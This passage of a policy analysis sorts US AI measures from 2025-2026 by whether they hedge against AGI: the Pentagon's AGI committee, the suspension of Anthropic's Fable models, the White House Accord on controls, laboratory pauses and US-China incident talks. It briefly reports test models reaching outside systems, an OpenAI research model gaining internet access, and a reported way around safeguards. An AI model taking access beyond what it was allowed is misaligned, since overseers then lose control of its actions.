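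The exercises are limited evidence because players in a simulation risk nothing and RAND's scenario presented a Chinese crash program and an American breakthrough one after the other. That sequence probably made a race seem more natural than it would have if, say, the first news had been of an American model escaping control. Still, the exercises support writing triggers early, because an official who has already agreed on what would count as proof of AGI is less likely to accept a company's definition in a crisis.

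### The AI Action Plan and the Pentagon's acceleration

Many government measures speed up the existing strategy, so they are neither hedges nor pivots. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 consists mostly of such measures. It has one section on enabling AI adoption and another on investing in "Interpretability, Control, and Robustness", according to the Federation of American Scientists. The research on control is a hedge, because it would be valuable whether AGI arrives in two years or twenty. Even so, the federation concluded in January 2026 that the government had invested heavily in developing and adopting AI but still lacked robust contingency plans for more dangerous systems.

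The armed forces moved faster. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, ordered all its components to become an "AI-first" force and described the transformation of warfare as a race. New frontier models must reach the troops within 30 days of public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Secretary Pete Hegseth also promised a "wartime approach" to people and policies that blocked the effort, and he listed testing and evaluation barriers among the obstacles, as Air University reports.

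The department's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee in May, in *Written Statement for the Record*, that its platform for frontier AI had 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 deployed AI agents. He credited AI with helping American forces strike some 13,000 targets in the war with Iran, and said it had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting from weeks to hours. Stanley has reasons to praise a program he runs, but the number of users alone shows that the American military is adopting AI faster than skeptics might expect.

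This still isn't a pivot around AGI. Stanley described the strategy as serving existing goals, such as defending the homeland and deterring China, and did not mention AGI. The department plans national computing centers of 100 megawatts or more, partly to train large models on classified data. A 100-megawatt center would be a thousandth the size of the cluster Aschenbrenner thought a national AGI project would need.

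He also reported that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. MAIM's supporters and critics had mostly discussed such attacks as hypothetical. The Iranian strikes were retaliation in a war that had already begun, so they are weak evidence of whether a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI. But they make protecting data centers a more urgent part of any hedge.

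### A committee on AGI

Congress has ordered one measure that is plainly a hedge. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and most of the other members are the second-ranking officers of the armed services and senior Pentagon officials.

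The law assigns the committee much of the work that hedgers recommend. The committee must forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and develop ways to defend against them. It must also write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist and examine how commanders could still override them (DefenseScoop, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, 2025). Its report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027, and the unclassified part must be public.

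The committee has few resources for so large a task. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own and required only one meeting every three months, so it might meet three or four times before it reports. As of June 30, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee on time. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing in March, which is a good sign, because committees of this kind tend to do little unless someone in Congress keeps asking.

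Its schedule also looks slow compared with the pace of the technology. At METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months per doubling, the length of task that AI can handle would grow about thirteenfold between the passing of the law and the report's due date, so a forecast made at the committee's first meeting would be well out of date by its last.

An amendment proposed in June 2026 in the US House of Representatives (2026) would also have given the Pentagon's AI office an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". A permanent office would suit this work better than a committee that ends in December 2027.

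### Eighteen days without Fable

The US government took its most dramatic AI measure of 2026 with little preparation. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the company's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

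Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but that officials seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government gave it no detailed written explanation to answer.

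The US government lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days, and Bove (2026) reports that Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department can restore the restrictions if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

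The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls the US order the country's first major use of export controls on AI models themselves instead of on chips. The order was an emergency measure, neither a hedge nor a pivot. A permanent ban on foreign access would have been part of a pivot, because it would have treated frontier AI as a national weapon and given up the foreign market.

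The order proved that the government could take a frontier model off the market within hours. But because the government had not published a trigger for such action, nobody outside it knew what standard Fable had failed, and other companies could not tell what would get their own models banned. The order also cut off American cybersecurity firms, some of which regained access to Mythos only in the last week of June.

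The resulting arrangements look more like a hedge. An executive order that month set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government a new frontier model up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. Sobhan adds that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Testing in that window would give officials some of the early warning that a hedge depends on, as long as companies keep volunteering.

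### The White House Accord and the laboratories' pauses

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of checks: controls on a model during training and use, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that sees the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems.

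The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The six companies have since agreed to have safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported on December 3 in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, the same day as the Pentagon committee's report.

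Outside audits are useful whether or not AI proves to be a turning point, so the accord is a hedge. It is a weak one because, under its text, the auditors' findings go to a committee of each company's own board, so it may do little to help the government notice a turning point. Trump himself sounded as if he favored a race when he spoke at the signing. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", and predicting that there would probably be no second place.

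Some companies have gone further and slowed down on their own. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it could now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30) that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

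Anthropic's six-week pause is equal to between a sixth and a third of the American lead over China, if that lead is four to nine months, but it probably shortens the lead by much less. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect may be this small partly because smaller-scale research at the company continues. The pause therefore gives up very little of the lead and gains the rest of the world very little time, though it may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal.

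The pauses matter more as practice for an agreed slowdown. A government that wanted one would need developers who could stop safely, restart, and show outsiders that they had stopped. OpenAI's halt system helps with stopping safely, but a company's own account of a pause doesn't verify that it happened.

### Talks with China

During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a formal dialogue about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements side by side. They are nearly the same, except that the American text uses the name *Super Intelligence* where the Chinese text uses *AI*. The White House said that the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*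 (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, pointed out that most governments have no AI department, so officials in a crisis might not know whom to call. The incident channel addresses this problem. The Cold War hotline was set up after a crisis, so setting up an AI channel before one would be an improvement.

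In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month and agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Military officials from the two countries had met in Washington at the start of the month to discuss crisis communication.

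None of this limits what either country can build. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that Greer said advanced chips, which he called "the crown jewels of American technology", were not part of the talks.

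The dialogue is therefore a hedge, and probably the best value of any on the American list. It costs almost nothing and could prevent a war started by a misunderstanding. It would also be the natural place to discuss inspections if either side wanted an agreed slowdown. But the channel works only if people trust the messages sent through it, and a government that has just lost control of a model might hesitate to tell its main rival, especially if the report revealed how capable the model was.

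### A hedging government and a betting economy

No American measure on this list amounts to a pivot, and some would need only modest changes to become much better hedges.

| Measure | Hedge, pivot or neither | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Mostly neither, with some hedging in its research on control | Emergency plans with triggers would make it a hedge |
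| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Neither | Cutting major weapons programs to pay for AGI would make it a pivot |
| Pentagon committee on AGI | Weak hedge | Its own staff, a budget and triggers would make it a strong one |
| Order on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Neither | Published standards would make it a hedge, and a lasting ban would make it part of a pivot |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Weak hedge | Audit results that reach the government would make it stronger |
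| US–China dialogue | Hedge | Verified limits on development would make it a pivot toward restraint |
| Laboratories' pauses | Hedge by companies | A long pause that rivals joined and could verify would be a pivot |

The classification leaves out private spending. American spending on data centers and their equipment is about 2.5% of GDP a year, roughly six times the share that Hendrycks and colleagues give for the Manhattan Project. The money comes from investors and companies that expect profits from many uses of AI, so it isn't a national AGI project. But it commits a large part of the economy to the expectation that AI will keep improving. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting thought that competition among companies was driving the race and that governments were mostly reacting to it.

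This makes the government's own hedges more important. If progress stalls, investments in a sprint will lose much of their value whether or not Washington chose to sprint. If progress speeds up, companies will have built much of the computing power needed for a pivot, but the government will still lack most of the plans, inspectors and secure facilities.

### Middle powers and dependence

Countries such as Canada, Germany and Japan are unlikely to lead the race to AGI, so they mainly have to choose whom to depend on. The June order showed the risk of dependence, because hospitals, banks and ministries around the world lost Anthropic's best models on the same evening. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. In January, the Federation of American Scientists had suggested that the United States consult its allies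 before taking major steps that affect access to advanced technology.

For a middle power, a pivot would mean building its own frontier laboratory, which few could afford and which would have a good chance of still finishing behind. A hedge would mean being able to change suppliers quickly. A government could keep an open-weight model running on computers inside the country, where no foreign government could switch it off. If the best open models are four months behind, then at the current rate of progress they can handle tasks a bit less than half as long as the leading closed models can. Most offices could tolerate that during an 18-day shutdown, but it would be a bigger problem for a cyber agency facing an attacker with the best model. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, relying on them would also replace some dependence on the United States with dependence on China for future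 versions. Countries that control something the leaders need, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines, can also bargain for guaranteed access. Canada's Privy Council Office began exploring such futures in spring 2025, when it co-hosted a one-day exercise with a Canadian think tank. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urged governments to start preparing for the hardest cases immediately, because time might be short.
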